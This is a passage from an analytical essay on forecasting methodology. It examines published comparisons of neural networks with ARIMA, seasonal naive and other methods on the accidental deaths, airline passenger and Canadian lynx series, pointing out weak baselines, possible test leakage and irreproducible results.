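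| ARIMA(4,0,3) | Gomes and Ludermir | 942,386 | 803 | 9.47% |
| AR(3) | Gomes and Ludermir | 1,109,648 | 861 | 10.22% |

The choice between MSE, MAE and MAPE makes no difference here, since all three rank the nine forecasts in the same order.

The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the 1977 figures, beats every network in the table, including the one from 2013. The best 2021 network's MSE has a standard deviation of about 98,000 across its starts, so a few runs may have done better than the seasonal naive forecast. The ARIMA(4,0,3) that the 2021 networks beat has eight times the MSE of the seasonal naive forecast. On all three measures, it is also less accurate than a constant forecast of 8,786 deaths a month.

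### Why three lags are not enough

Gomes and Ludermir fitted autoregressions to decide how many lags each series needed, then gave their networks the same number of inputs. The deaths series needed three lags, so each network is an NN(1, 2, 3; 3), with 16 weights, or 17 when λ is free.

A model with three lags has to infer the time of year from the last three counts, which are often ambiguous. There were 7,874 deaths in November 1976 and 8,647 in December, and the count then fell to 7,792 in January. April and May 1976 had similar counts, 7,925 and 8,623, but the count then rose to 8,945 in June. The model's only other input is the count from the month before each pair, which was 8,488 in October and 7,767 in March. Lag 12 makes the two cases easy to distinguish, because there were 7,717 deaths in January 1976 and 9,556 in June 1975.

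An autoregression with three lags, or even two, can produce a yearly cycle. But if the model is stationary, the cycle dies away as the forecast goes further ahead, and its shape is much too simple for this series, in which deaths often rise from September to October and then fall in November. A network with three lags can produce a cycle whose shape fits better, which may be how these networks beat the AR(3), but it still lacks the most useful information, the number of deaths in the same month a year earlier.

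Adding lag 12 to the inputs would have been a simple remedy, as would adding seasonal terms to the ARIMA model. More hidden units, a better search or a more flexible curve would not fix the problem. Gomes and Ludermir acknowledge that ARIMA and the other comparison models might do better with a different number of lags, and say they aimed to show the benefit of adding ordinary training after the global search. The results support that more modest claim, since ordinary training lowered the average test error on the deaths series for all three versions of the curve.

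### Problems in the 2021 tables

The ARIMA results have other problems. According to the text, Gomes and Ludermir tried models of the form ARIMA(p,1,q), with p and q from 0 to 4, and kept the one with the lowest AIC. But the tables list an ARIMA(4,0,3), which involves no differencing, so either the label or the description is wrong. Neither form has seasonal terms.

Dividing the sum of squared errors by the MSE shows how many months each row covers. For the AR(3) and the networks, the training rows give 57, as expected for 60 months with the first three used only as inputs. For the ARIMA model, 23,524,333 / 326,727 gives 72, so its "training" error covers the entire series, including the test year, as it does in the tables for the other five series. The training errors of the ARIMA model and the networks are therefore not comparable. If the ARIMA model was also fitted to all 72 months, it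 had an unfair advantage in the test, which makes its poor result even stranger.

A difference in forecast horizon would explain it. The AR(3)'s MSE rises from 404,700 in training to 1,109,648 in the test, while the best network's rises only from 215,095 to 251,394. The contrast is extreme on the internet series, where the AR(4)'s MSE rises from 8.67 to 3,662 and the best network's from 7.97 to 12.06. We would expect this if the linear models had to forecast all twelve test values from the end of the training data, while the networks received each true value before forecasting the next. A linear model without seasonal terms gradually returns to the average when it forecasts many months ahead, so its error would be close to that of the constant forecast in the table, as it is here. If the linear forecasts were in fact one-step forecasts, they were remarkably bad, since repeating the previous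 month's value gives an MSE of about 529,000.

The networks' test errors are also in some doubt. Training stops when the error on a validation set has risen five times in a row, but the study divides the deaths series only into 60 training months and 12 test months, so the validation months must have come from one of these. If they came from the test months, in 1978, the networks' errors are too low.

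Gomes and Ludermir support their ranking of the networks with t-tests, and every difference they test on this series is significant at the 5 per cent level. Each test compares 100 random starts of one network with 100 of another, so the results show that retraining the networks would probably give the same ranking for 1978. They are no evidence that the ranking would hold in 1979, because every start is scored on the same twelve months.

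### Was the 2013 contest equal?

Adhikari and Agrawal used a sensible linear model, which clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast. They chose four hidden units for their network because other numbers gave larger errors. If they measured those errors on 1978, the test set, this choice gave the network a small advantage, but it still forecast less accurately than the linear model.

But much of the margin, an MSE of 39,811 against 139,944, may come from the forecast horizon. Hamzaçebi's design forecasts a whole year at once, so the network had to predict December 1978 with data that ended in December 1977. The seasonal ARIMA model can forecast a year at once or one month at a time. With Brockwell and Davis's values for θ and Θ, its MSE for 1978 is about 50,000 if it forecasts one month at a time. If all the forecasts start from December 1977, the MSE is about 100,000 with a constant and 125,000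 without one. The published 39,811 looks much more like a one-step result.

The difference is so large because deaths rose from August onwards. A one-step forecast for September is made with August's 9,827 deaths already in the data, so it is higher as a result. A forecast of the whole year made in advance misses the rise, just as the seasonal naive forecast does. Over a full year, the seasonal ARIMA model would therefore have been roughly as accurate as repeating the previous year's figures, and only a little more accurate than the network. With only twelve errors to average, a gap of that size would mean very little.

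### Five more forecasts, for early 1979

In *Forecasting Techniques*, another chapter of their textbook, Brockwell and Davis fit several linear methods to all 72 months and forecast January to June 1979 from December 1978. The actual counts were 7,798, 7,406, 8,363, 8,460, 9,217 and 9,316. The table below adds a seasonal naive row to their results.

| Method | RMSE, January–June 1979 |
| --- | --- |
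| ARAR | 253 |
| Seasonal naive | 339 |
| Seasonal Holt–Winters | 401 |
| ARIMA with error terms at lags 1, 6, 12 and 13 | 501 |
| Seasonal ARIMA (0,1,1)(0,1,1) | 583 |
| Holt–Winters without seasons | 1,143 |

The Holt–Winters methods estimate the level and trend of a series and update those estimates after each observation. The seasonal version also estimates an effect for each month. ARAR first removes the most persistent pattern and then fits an autoregression with a few selected lags to what is left. On this series, the first step subtracts 0.978 times the previous year's count for the same month, so ARAR is close to a seasonal naive forecast with a correction for recent months.

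The seasonal ARIMA model, which won easily in 2013, is less accurate here than repeating the previous year's figures. All six of its forecasts are too high, by between 186 and 963 deaths. Part of the error comes from the model's constant, which makes the predicted year-on-year increase keep growing and adds 173 deaths (six times 28.8) to the forecast by June. The two ARIMA models have almost the same AICc, 855.5 and 855.6, and both forecast badly, so a model that passes the usual checks on past data can still be a poor guide to the next six months.

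Six values are too few to rank methods in general, and the chapter says the order is "by no means universal". On Australian wine sales, ARAR does worse than seasonal Holt–Winters, which does worse than a model with twelve error terms fitted to year-on-year changes in log sales.

### The weak-baseline problem

When a paper introduces a new kind of network, it includes an ARIMA model for comparison. The researchers have little reason to spend weeks improving that model, and any fault in it makes the network look better. Gomes and Ludermir put a great deal of work into their networks but used an automatic search without seasonal terms to choose their ARIMA model. Their published numbers show that the networks beat this particular model, but that is almost no evidence about whether networks suit the deaths series better than a properly chosen linear model.

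*Comparative Analysis of Seasonal Mixed Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average* (Ibrahim, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness. It uses a different series, monthly US injuries and deaths from natural hazards between 2000 and 2022, and reports that a network beat a seasonal ARIMA model. On the twelve test months, the network had an MAE of 13.75 and the ARIMA model 42.9.

Every ARIMA forecast is 7.4, 20.1, 54.6 or 148.4, which are the second, third, fourth and fifth powers of e. Someone appears to have rounded the logarithms of the forecasts to whole numbers before converting them back, so that the model could not forecast anything between 55 and 148. The seasonal naive forecast, which Ibrahim and colleagues do not report, also beats this ARIMA model, with an MAE of 39.7.

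Their network, by contrast, is suspiciously accurate. It matches ten of the twelve test months exactly, in a series that ranges from 2 to 1,035 casualties. No method could forecast storm casualties that precisely, so the network had probably seen most of the test months during training.

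## Airline passengers: thirteen networks against one seasonal ARIMA model

Faraway and Chatfield used the standard seasonal ARIMA model for the airline series, so a poor choice of ARIMA model can't explain the result. Most of their networks had the value from 12 months earlier as an input. The best networks forecast 1960 slightly better than the ARIMA model did, and the worst was off by more than 200,000 passengers in a typical month. A linear regression on three lagged values did about as well as the best network.

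### The series and its logarithms

The data are monthly totals of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. The monthly average rose from 127 thousand in 1949 to 476 thousand in 1960. Traffic peaks in July or August and is usually lowest in November. The gap between the busiest and quietest months grew from 44 thousand to 232 thousand over the same period.

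Statisticians call this multiplicative seasonality because the seasonal swings are roughly proportional to the level. On the log scale, the gap between the busiest and quietest months was far more even, though not constant, at 0.35 in 1949 and 0.47 in 1960. Box and Jenkins therefore took logarithms, differenced at lags 1 and 12, and fitted the (0,1,1)(0,1,1) model, which forecasters now call the airline model.

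Taking logarithms improves this model's forecasts. When Faraway and Chatfield fitted it to the raw totals instead, its squared forecast errors for 1960 rose by 34 per cent. But choosing a transformation is awkward, and statisticians had argued about it since the 1970s. Faraway and Chatfield hoped that a network could work on the raw data without one.

### The claim from 1991

They also wanted to see whether they could repeat an earlier success. Tang, de Almeida and Fishwick (1991) had compared networks with Box-Jenkins models on three series. The methods did about equally well on series with long memory, in which values far apart are still related, and the networks did better on series with short memory. Tang and colleagues called networks "robust" and said they gave good long-term forecasts and needed little data, although finding the right size and training settings was a problem. A follow-up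 on 16 series, *Feedforward Neural Nets as Models for Time Series Forecasting*, reported the same pattern.

Faraway and Chatfield built their own networks because they could not exactly replicate those of Tang and colleagues. The 1991 paper gave too few details of how its networks were fitted, so Faraway and Chatfield had to guess, for example, that the data had been divided by 1,000. They also worked out that some of the 1991 networks apparently had more weights than there were observations.

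### Thirteen networks, twelve months

Faraway and Chatfield fitted each model to the 132 months through December 1959. They forecast the 12 months of 1960 both all at once from December 1959 and one month at a time without re-estimating the parameters.

Their first attempts failed. By default, the software applied the logistic curve to the output as well as the hidden units, so no forecast could exceed 1, while the data run from 104 to 622. After they fixed that, the fitting routine still did not converge sensibly because the random starting weights were on the wrong scale for the data. Dividing the data by 100 solved this, but dividing by 1,000 caused convergence problems again.

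Training NN(1, 12; 2) from different random starting weights led to seven different local minima. The MSE of their whole-year forecasts ranged from 275 to 367 (in squared thousands of passengers, as are all the MSEs below). The ARIMA model's MSE was 326, so a researcher who trained this network once could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the starting weights. The minimum with the best fit to the training data did not give the best forecasts.

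Keeping the best of at least 50 fits makes the forecasts fairly stable, but the weights still vary, so it would be a mistake to read any meaning into individual weights. On a web page for the paper, Faraway and Chatfield report a later rerun of NN(1, 12; 2) in R. In the rerun, the two hidden units have output weights of 49.6 and −28.3, compared with −15.6 and 31.3 in the original example, but none of the twelve forecasts differs by more than about 4,000 passengers.

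The table gives the results for all thirteen networks. The last two columns are sums of squared errors over the 12 months, with the data divided by 100. Multiplying by 833 converts them to MSEs.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Whole year ahead | One month ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN(1–4; 2) | 13 | −333 | −283 | 58.52 | 1.03 |
| NN(1–13; 2) | 31 | −545 | −428 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
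| NN(1–13; 4) | 61 | −605 | −375 | 4.12 | 1.12 |
| NN(1, 12; 2) | 9 | −456 | −422 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| NN(1, 12; 4) | 17 | −448 | −383 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| NN(1, 12; 10) | 41 | −424 | −268 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| NN(1, 2, 12; 2) | 11 | −459 | −418 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| NN(1, 2, 12; 4) | 21 | −455 | −375 | 6.82 | 1.03 |
| NN(1, 2, 12, 13; 2) | 13 | −543 | −494 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| NN(1, 2, 12, 13; 4) | 25 | −543 | −449 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
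| NN(1, 12, 13; 1) | 6 | −537 | −514 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 2) | 11 | −543 | −501 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 4) | 21 | −547 | −467 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2 | −556 | −546 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Linear regression on lags 1, 12 and 13 | 4 | −541 | −526 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Seven of the thirteen networks beat the ARIMA model over the whole year, but only two did so one month ahead. The winning margins are small, since an error of 0.33 means a typical miss of 16.6 thousand passengers a month and 0.39 means 18.0 thousand.

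Simple rules help show how hard 1960 was to forecast. Repeating the 1959 figures scores 3.09, because traffic kept growing. Raising each 1959 figure by 12.4 per cent, the growth in total traffic from 1958 to 1959, scores 0.34. That is as good as nearly all the networks and better than the ARIMA model, and it takes one multiplication per month. The result was a little lucky, though. Faraway and Chatfield tried a similar rule that in effect uses the 20 per cent growth from December 1958 to December 1959, and it scored 2.16.

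The choice of lags matters most. NN(1–4; 2), the kind of network that someone with no training in time series might try, has no input from the same month a year earlier, and its whole-year forecasts are useless. The good networks all use lags 1 and 12, sometimes with 2 or 13. Faraway and Chatfield chose those lags from what they knew about seasonal ARIMA models, so the networks that matched Box and Jenkins's model relied partly on Box and Jenkins's own analysis. They also tried to find the lags by looking for large weights in NN(1–13; 2). This more or less worked here, but their experience with another series suggested that it usually would not, and they knew of no general method for choosing the inputs.

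### Why AIC picked a bad network

Choosing the network with the lowest AIC would select NN(1–13; 4), whose whole-year error is more than ten times the ARIMA model's. Choosing by lowest BIC would select NN(1, 12, 13; 1), which has one of the lowest whole-year errors.

The AIC and BIC both add a penalty for each weight to the same measure of fit, n ln(S/n), with n = 119 for these two networks. S is 0.26 for the large network and 1.18 for the small one, so the large network is ahead by about 180 points before any penalty. It also has 55 more weights. The AIC penalty is 2 points per weight, or 110 for the extra weights, which leaves the large network ahead by about 70. The BIC penalty is about 5.8 points per weight, or 318 for the extra weights, which puts the small network ahead by nearly 140.

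A network with 61 weights can easily fit 119 values closely, and the AIC's penalty of 2 per weight is too small to correct for that. The corrected AIC adds about 139 more points to the large network's score and selects NN(1, 12, 13; 2), which forecasts as well as the BIC's choice. An analyst could have made either choice in December 1959, before seeing any test data, so the score of 0.33 is not just the result of picking the best of thirteen networks in hindsight.

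To see how extra hidden units spoil the forecasts, Faraway and Chatfield also plotted the forecasts of NN(1, 2, 12; 2) and NN(1, 2, 12; 4) along a line through the densest part of the data. The larger network's curve follows the training data more closely in the middle range, but falls much too low at high values. This matters because the series is growing. The largest lag-12 input in training was 505 thousand, from August 1958, while forecasting the summer of 1960 requires inputs of 548 thousand and 559 thousand.

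### An almost straight surface

The good networks are close to linear along the directions where most of the data lie. The hidden units that matter operate in the middle of the logistic curve, where it is nearly straight. Faraway and Chatfield confirmed this with two other methods that can fit curves of any shape. One, a generalized additive model, estimates a separate curve for each lag and adds them up. The curve for lag 2 was indistinguishable from no effect, and those for lags 1, 12 and 13 were close to straight lines.

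So they tried an ordinary linear regression on the raw data. In thousands of passengers, it is

ŷₜ = 3.22 + 0.7824yₜ₋₁ + 1.0720yₜ₋₁₂ − 0.8394yₜ₋₁₃

Its whole-year error of 0.32 is lower than that of any network, and so is its BIC.

The formula is linear, but it can handle swings that grow with the level because it raises last year's figures by a percentage. Since 0.7824 × 1.0720 is almost exactly 0.8394, the equation is equivalent to a rule with two steps. The first step raises the figure for the same month of the previous year by 7.2 per cent and adds 14.8. The second adds 78 per cent of the amount by which the previous month's actual figure exceeded its own first-step figure. For January 1960, the first step gives 1.072 × 360 + 14.8 = 400.7. For December 1959 it gives 376.1, and the actual figure was 405, which is 28.9 higher. Adding 78 per cent of 28.9 to 400.7 makes the forecast 423.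 The actual total was 417.

A weight above 1 on lag 12 therefore makes the seasonal swings grow every year, even though the formula is linear. Differencing fixes that weight at 1, which is probably why the ARIMA model needs logarithms and the regression doesn't.

Taking logarithms did not help the networks. NN(1, 12, 13; 2) scored 0.44 on the logged data, against 0.33 on the raw totals. A network with lags 1 to 4, fitted to the logs after both kinds of differencing, scored 4.35, about twice the error of assuming that the differenced logs would be zero. Faraway and Chatfield point out that very little nonlinearity remains for a network to model once the data are in logs.

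### How much depends on March 1960

The regression equation is published in full, so anyone can recompute its twelve forecasts. When forecasting the whole year, it predicts 463 thousand passengers for March 1960, but the actual total was 419 thousand. March accounts for 61 per cent of the regression's squared error for the year, and its contribution is more than three times the gap of 0.06 between the best network and the ARIMA model.

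March 1960 also explains an oddity in the results. One-month-ahead forecasts ought to be more accurate than forecasts of a whole year, but for the ARIMA model, the regression and most of the better networks they are less accurate. March had been busier than April in ten of the previous eleven years. In 1960 March was weak and April was strong, with 461 thousand passengers. A forecaster who knows the weak March figure lowers the forecast for April, which is exactly wrong. The regression's April forecast is 449 thousand without the March figure and 415 thousand with it. Together the two months make up 71 per cent of its one-month-ahead error. (Easter moved from March in 1959 to April in 1960, which may have contributed, but it also fell in late April in 1957, when March was still the busier month.)

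### Eighteen months instead of twelve

Faraway and Chatfield then moved the start of the test back to July 1959, which left 126 months for fitting and 18 for testing. The ARIMA model beat all nine networks they tried, at both horizons.

| Model | Whole 18 months ahead | One month ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| NN(1, 12; 2) | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 1) | 2.59 | 0.66 |
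| NN(1, 12, 13; 2) | 2.05 | 0.60 |
| NN(1, 2, 12, 13; 2) | 18.10 | 1.48 |

The sums now cover 18 errors, so they should be about 50% larger than before. The ARIMA model's sum rose roughly as expected, from 0.39 to 0.61. The sum for NN(1, 12, 13; 1), which again has the best BIC of the networks, is nearly eight times its earlier 0.33. This is partly because forecasts more than a year ahead use the network's own output for lag 12 as well as lag 1, so earlier errors affect both inputs. These results are poor support for the 1991 claim that networks are good at long-term forecasting.

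The longer test also reverses a ranking among the networks. In one-month-ahead forecasts for 1960, the small networks without lag 13 beat those with it (0.34 against 0.50, for example), although adding lag 13 roughly halves the squared error on the training data. Over 18 months, the networks with lags 1, 12 and 13 do better, with 0.60 against 0.99 for two hidden units. Leaving out lag 13 probably helped in the earlier test because the spring of 1960 was unusual.

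### The same models in later studies

Adhikari and Agrawal fitted the airline model and three of the 1998 networks to the same 132 months. The table compares their MSEs for 1960 with those reported in 1998.

| Model | 1998, whole year ahead | 1998, one month ahead | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 326 | 361 | 189 |
| NN(1, 12; 2) | 292 | 283 | 286 |
| NN(1, 2, 12; 2) | 283 | 242 | 249 |
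| NN(1, 12, 13; 2) | 275 | 417 | 2,532 |

Two of the networks come within 3 per cent of the one-month-ahead results from 1998, which suggests that the 2013 forecasts are also one month ahead. The third does much worse, with an MSE of 2,532, almost the same as the 2,571 from repeating the 1959 figures. The lags can't be at fault, because a network that gives lag 13 no weight is NN(1, 12; 2), so good training should produce a fit at least as close. The most likely causes are a poor local minimum or a mistake in preparing the inputs. The 2013 results alone would suggest that lag 13 ruins a network, but the network that includes it looks best in the whole-year results from 1998.

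The ARIMA result is harder to explain. The model has two parameters and no random starts, yet its MSE fell from 326 or 361 to 189. Switching software usually changes ARIMA estimates only slightly, and neither forecast horizon gives a figure close to 189.

The same researchers also published the opposite ranking. *Combining Multiple Time Series Models Through A Robust Weighted Mechanism* (Adhikari and Agrawal, 2013) tests a way to average several forecasts and reports the separate models' errors for comparison. In this paper, the airline model has an MSE of 412 and a MAPE of 3.71 per cent, while a seasonal network with one hidden unit has lower errors of 196 and 2.58 per cent. In their book, the airline model has 189 and 2.24 per cent, and the one-unit seasonal network has 676 and 5.14 per cent. The test months must be the same, because the support vector machine has identical errors in both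 works.

The seasonal network again uses the design from *Improving artificial neural networks' performance in seasonal time series forecasting* (Hamzaçebi, 2008). In the book, its MSE is 676 with one hidden unit, 276 with two and 556 with three. Such erratic variation is probably due more to chance in training than to the number of units.

The ranking also depends on the error measure. In the book, the support vector machine has a lower MSE than the airline model (177 against 189) but a higher MAE and MAPE.

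Suhartono, Subanar and Guritno (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Forecasting Models for Trend and Seasonal Time Series*, held back the last 24 months instead of 12. Based on the 1998 results, they gave their networks lags 1, 12 and 13, and they trained each network from 50 random starts.

| Model | Training MSE | Test MSE | Test MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 1) | 93 | 1,282 | 7.3% |
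| Classical decomposition | 215 | 1,355 | 6.2% |
| ARIMA (1,1,0)(0,1,1) | 89 | 1,527 | 7.6% |
| Seasonal ARIMA (0,1,1)(0,1,1) | 89 | 1,694 | 8.0% |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 3) | 70 | 11,216 | 12.4% |
| NN(1, 12, 13; 2) | 86 | 299,713 | 88.4% |

Decomposition, which multiplies an estimated trend by a fixed factor for each month, is the oldest method here and fits the training data worst. On the test data it has the best MAPE and MAE, while the smallest network has the best MSE. The networks with two and three hidden units fit the training data better, but they forecast worse than simply repeating the 1958 figures for both test years, which gives an MSE of 5,928. Suhartono and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They also used the test months to choose the size of the network, so the smallest network's MSE of 1,282 is somewhat too favorable.

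In the 1998 study, the best network had a whole-year MSE of 275, and the airline model had one of 326. Published MSEs for the airline model alone, on the same twelve months, range from 189 to 412. Differences in how researchers run the comparison therefore change the MSE by more than the gap between the two methods, so the comparison can't reliably detect a gap that small.

### A MAPE of 1.37 per cent

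Gomes and Ludermir report the lowest percentage errors in these studies, with a MAPE of 1.37 per cent for a network called DAN2 and 1.31 per cent for the best of their own networks. They calculated these errors on the logarithms of the passenger totals, so the figures are not directly comparable with the airline model's 2.24 per cent in Adhikari and Agrawal's book.

DAN2 has a different design from the other networks in this section. Ghiassi, Saidane and Zimbra tested it on several standard series in *A dynamic artificial neural network model for forecasting time series events* (2005), and reported that it was more accurate than traditional networks and ARIMA models. As Velásquez-Henao, Franco-Cardona and Olaya-Morales (2012), in *A Review of DAN2 (Dynamic Architecture for Artificial Neural Networks) Model*, explain, it starts with an ordinary autoregression, F₀, and adds layers one at a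 time:

Fₖ = aₖ + bₖFₖ₋₁ + cₖ cos(μₖα) + dₖ sin(μₖα)

Here α is the angle between the list of lagged values and a list of ones. It is zero when all the lagged values are equal and grows as they become more uneven. For each new layer, the program tries a range of values for μₖ, finds the other four numbers by least squares, and keeps the earlier layers fixed. The whole network multiplies out to an autoregression plus a sum of waves in α.

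Velásquez-Henao and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy of DAN2 on another of its test series, the count of internet users. Their version had test MSEs of 5.09 and 6.46, compared with 4.15 and 3.87 in the 2005 paper. When they asked for details of the training procedure, Ghiassi replied that there was no free implementation because a commercial one was planned. Gomes and Ludermir also had to write their own version, so their DAN2 may differ from the original.

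On the airline data, their DAN2 has an MAE of 0.084 in natural logarithms. An error of that size means the forecast is about 8 per cent too low or 9 per cent too high. Dividing 0.084 by 6.15, the average logarithm of the 1960 totals, gives the published MAPE of 1.37 per cent. This is a percentage of a logarithm, so it depends on the units. If Gomes and Ludermir had counted passengers singly instead of in thousands, every logarithm would have been 6.9 higher, and the same forecasts would have had a MAPE of 0.64 per cent.

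The comparison also has the same weakness as their work on accidental deaths. None of the models uses lag 12, because the linear models are an AR(5) and an ARIMA(4,0,2) without seasonal terms, and the networks have five lags. The table shows the results alongside the seasonal naive forecast on the same log scale.

| Forecast for 1960 | MAE of logs | MAPE of logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAN2 | 0.084 | 1.37% |
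| Same month of 1959 | 0.106 | 1.72% |
| ARIMA(4,0,2) | 0.143 | 2.32% |
| AR(5) | 0.147 | 2.39% |

DAN2 is only about a fifth more accurate than repeating the 1959 figures, and both linear models are less accurate than repeating them. The airline model's 2.24 per cent error in passengers corresponds to about 0.022 in logs, or a MAPE of roughly 0.36 per cent on the scale that Gomes and Ludermir used. Even with the higher error of 3.71 per cent from Adhikari and Agrawal's other paper, its MAPE would be about 0.6 per cent, less than half of DAN2's.

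## Canadian lynx: a ten-year cycle and fourteen test years

The lynx series should suit neural networks better than the deaths or airline data, because its cycle rises slowly and falls fast, which a linear model can't easily imitate. Kajitani, Hipel and McLeod (2005), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, found that a network with nine weights forecast the last 14 years more accurately than a linear model and a well-known nonlinear one. Adhikari and Agrawal found that an AR(12) forecast the same 14 years much more accurately than a network, but another of their papers gives the AR(12) an MSE two and a half times as large, which removes nearly all of its advantage over the network.

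### The counts and the cycle

The data are the numbers of lynx trapped each year from 1821 to 1934 in the Mackenzie River district of north-west Canada. They come from the archives of the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur trader. The ecologists Elton and Nicholson analysed them in 1942. Florida State University's *The Lynx time series* lists all 114 counts, which average 1,538 and range from 39 in 1889 to 6,991 in 1904.

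From 1828 to 1925 the peaks are 9 to 12 years apart, with an average gap of 9.7 years. A rise usually takes five or six years and a fall three or four. For example, the count fell from 6,721 in 1866 to 687 in 1868, and from 3,790 in 1916 to 81 in 1918.

Ecologists usually explain the cycle by the lynx's main prey, the snowshoe hare. When there are many lynx they reduce the number of hares, the lynx then go hungry and decline, the hares recover, and the lynx follow. A little algebra shows what this implies for a model that has no data on hares. Let L and H be the logarithms of the lynx and hare populations, measured from their averages, and suppose that

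Lₜ = aLₜ₋₁ + bHₜ₋₁

Hₜ = cHₜ₋₁ − dLₜ₋₁

where a, b, c and d are positive. Eliminating H gives

Lₜ = (a + c)Lₜ₋₁ − (ac + bd)Lₜ₋₂

which is an autoregression with a positive weight on lag 1 and a negative weight on lag 2. The lynx data do have a strong negative partial autocorrelation at lag 2, of −0.588. *Time series modelling on the Canadian lynx data*, a section of a manual for the R language, suggests that this reflects the timescale of the interaction with hares, but warns that the pattern alone can't prove the mechanism.

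The real food web is more complicated. Tyson and Haines, in *Modelling the Canada lynx and snowshoe hare*, include coyotes and great horned owls as well as lynx, and find that the owls affect how low the hare population falls. The data count trapped lynx, which is only a rough guide to the number alive. Moran (1953), in *The statistical analysis of the Canadian Lynx cycle*, showed that the trapping figures were related to the weather.

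### From two lags to a threshold

Moran also fitted the first modern time series model to these data. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Canadian lynx series* explains, he noticed that the peaks were sharp and high while the troughs were smooth and shallow, and that logarithms made the swings roughly symmetric about the average. Nearly everyone since has used logarithms too, usually to base 10. With xₜ for the logarithm of the count, Moran's AR(2) is

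xₜ = 1.05 + 1.41xₜ₋₁ − 0.77xₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Since 1.41² − 4 × 0.77 is negative, the equation produces cycles. After a disturbance, the modelled series returns to its average in waves 9.9 years long, each about 28 per cent as high as the one before. New random errors keep the cycle going.

Later analysts often added a fixed regular wave to a short autoregression. In 1977 Howell Tong proposed an AR(11) instead, which has enough lags to cover a whole cycle. But the lynx count falls faster than it rises. It rose in 70 of the 113 years after 1821 and fell in 43. Adding lags to an autoregression with normally distributed errors can't reproduce this, because its output has the same statistical properties when run backwards, so its rises and falls take equally long on average.

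Tong's answer was the threshold model, which Goracci dates to 1978 in *Revisiting the Canadian Lynx Time Series Analysis Through TARMA Models* (2020). The model uses one autoregression if the count a fixed number of years earlier was below a threshold, and another otherwise. Statisticians call it a self-exciting threshold autoregression, or SETAR, because the series' own past determines which autoregression applies. The version Tong published for the lynx in 1983, SETAR(2; 6, 3), has six lags in one autoregression and three in the other.

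Two formulas might help because the count usually fell if it had been above 1,800 two years earlier (32 of 37 years) and usually rose if it had not (64 of 75 years). A single linear formula can capture part of this pattern through its negative weight on lag 2, but it has to use the same weights in both phases.

A later variant replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Rech (2002), in *Modelling and Forecasting Economic Time Series*, a doctoral thesis on neural networks, re-estimated one such model, by Timo Teräsvirta, on the lynx counts up to 1890:

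xₜ = 1.15xₜ₋₁ + G × (−1.35xₜ₋₂ + 1.61xₜ₋₃ − 0.68xₜ₋₄ + 0.12xₜ₋₉ − 0.06xₜ₋₁₁) + εₜ

G = 1/(1 + exp(−3.37(xₜ₋₃ − 3.02)))

The switch G is the same logistic curve that networks use. If the count three years earlier was far below 1,050 (whose logarithm is 3.02), G is close to zero and the forecast logarithm is 1.15 times last year's, so a count of 100 leads to a forecast of 200. If that earlier count was far above 1,050, G is close to 1 and the terms in brackets pull a high count down.

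By 2005 researchers had tried almost every type of nonlinear model on these data. Kajitani and colleagues report that nearly all of these models fitted better than Moran's AR(2), and that statisticians most often recommended Tong's threshold model.

### Moran's equation from 1921 to 1934

Most published comparisons use the first 100 years to build the models and the last 14 to test them. The table shows the forecasts from Moran's equation for those 14 years, each based on the two years before it.

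| Year | Lynx trapped | Forecast | Error in base-10 logs | Share of total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 229 | 283 | −0.092 | 4% |
| 1922 | 399 | 648 | −0.211 | 19% |
| 1923 | 1,132 | 795 | 0.154 | 10% |
| 1924 | 2,432 | 2,255 | 0.033 | 0% |
| 1925 | 3,574 | 2,970 | 0.080 | 3% |
| 1926 | 2,935 | 2,836 | 0.015 | 0% |
| 1927 | 1,537 | 1,597 | −0.017 | 0% |
| 1928 | 529 | 747 | −0.150 | 10% |
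| 1929 | 485 | 273 | 0.249 | 27% |
| 1930 | 662 | 549 | 0.081 | 3% |
| 1931 | 1,000 | 911 | 0.041 | 1% |
| 1932 | 1,590 | 1,282 | 0.093 | 4% |
| 1933 | 2,657 | 1,795 | 0.170 | 13% |
| 1934 | 3,396 | 2,590 | 0.118 | 6% |

The MSE is 0.016 and the MAE is 0.107. An error of 0.107 in base-10 logarithms means the actual count is 28 per cent above the forecast or 22 per cent below it. Repeating the previous year's count gives an MSE of 0.069, so two lags remove three-quarters of the squared error.

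Two years account for nearly half of the remaining error. In 1922 the population was recovering from a deep trough, and Moran's equation predicted faster growth than occurred. In 1929 the equation predicted that the decline of the previous two years would continue, but it had almost stopped. A model that predicted those two years accurately would look much better than Moran's even if it were no better in the other twelve.

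Moran fitted his equation to the whole series, including these 14 years, so its error on them is not a fair test of forecasting. The advantage seems small, though, since his equation has an RMSE of 0.128 on the test years and Kajitani and colleagues' AR(2) has 0.134.

A bigger problem is that the test years were unusually easy to forecast. Kajitani and colleagues' AR(2) has an RMSE of 0.238 on the training years, so its MSE is more than three times as large there as on the test years. For 1917, Moran's equation forecasts 2,631 lynx, but trappers caught 674. The squared error for that year alone is 0.350, more than the total for all 14 test years (0.229). The test set begins just after the hardest stretch in decades, so it contains none of the sudden collapses that a nonlinear model might forecast better.

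### A small network against the threshold model

Kajitani and colleagues split the first 100 years into a training set and a validation set, trying validation sets of 5 to 80 years. They also tried different activation functions in the hidden units, including a linear one. For each choice of lags and number of hidden units, they kept the version for which the larger of the training and validation errors was smallest. This guards against choosing a network that overfits the training data or does well in validation by luck.

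They also reported the versions with the lowest error on the test years, which a forecaster in 1920 could not have identified. The table includes some of both.

| Model | Test RMSE, version chosen by validation | Test RMSE, version chosen on the test years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NN(1; 2) | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| NN(1, 2; 1) | 0.138 | 0.130 |
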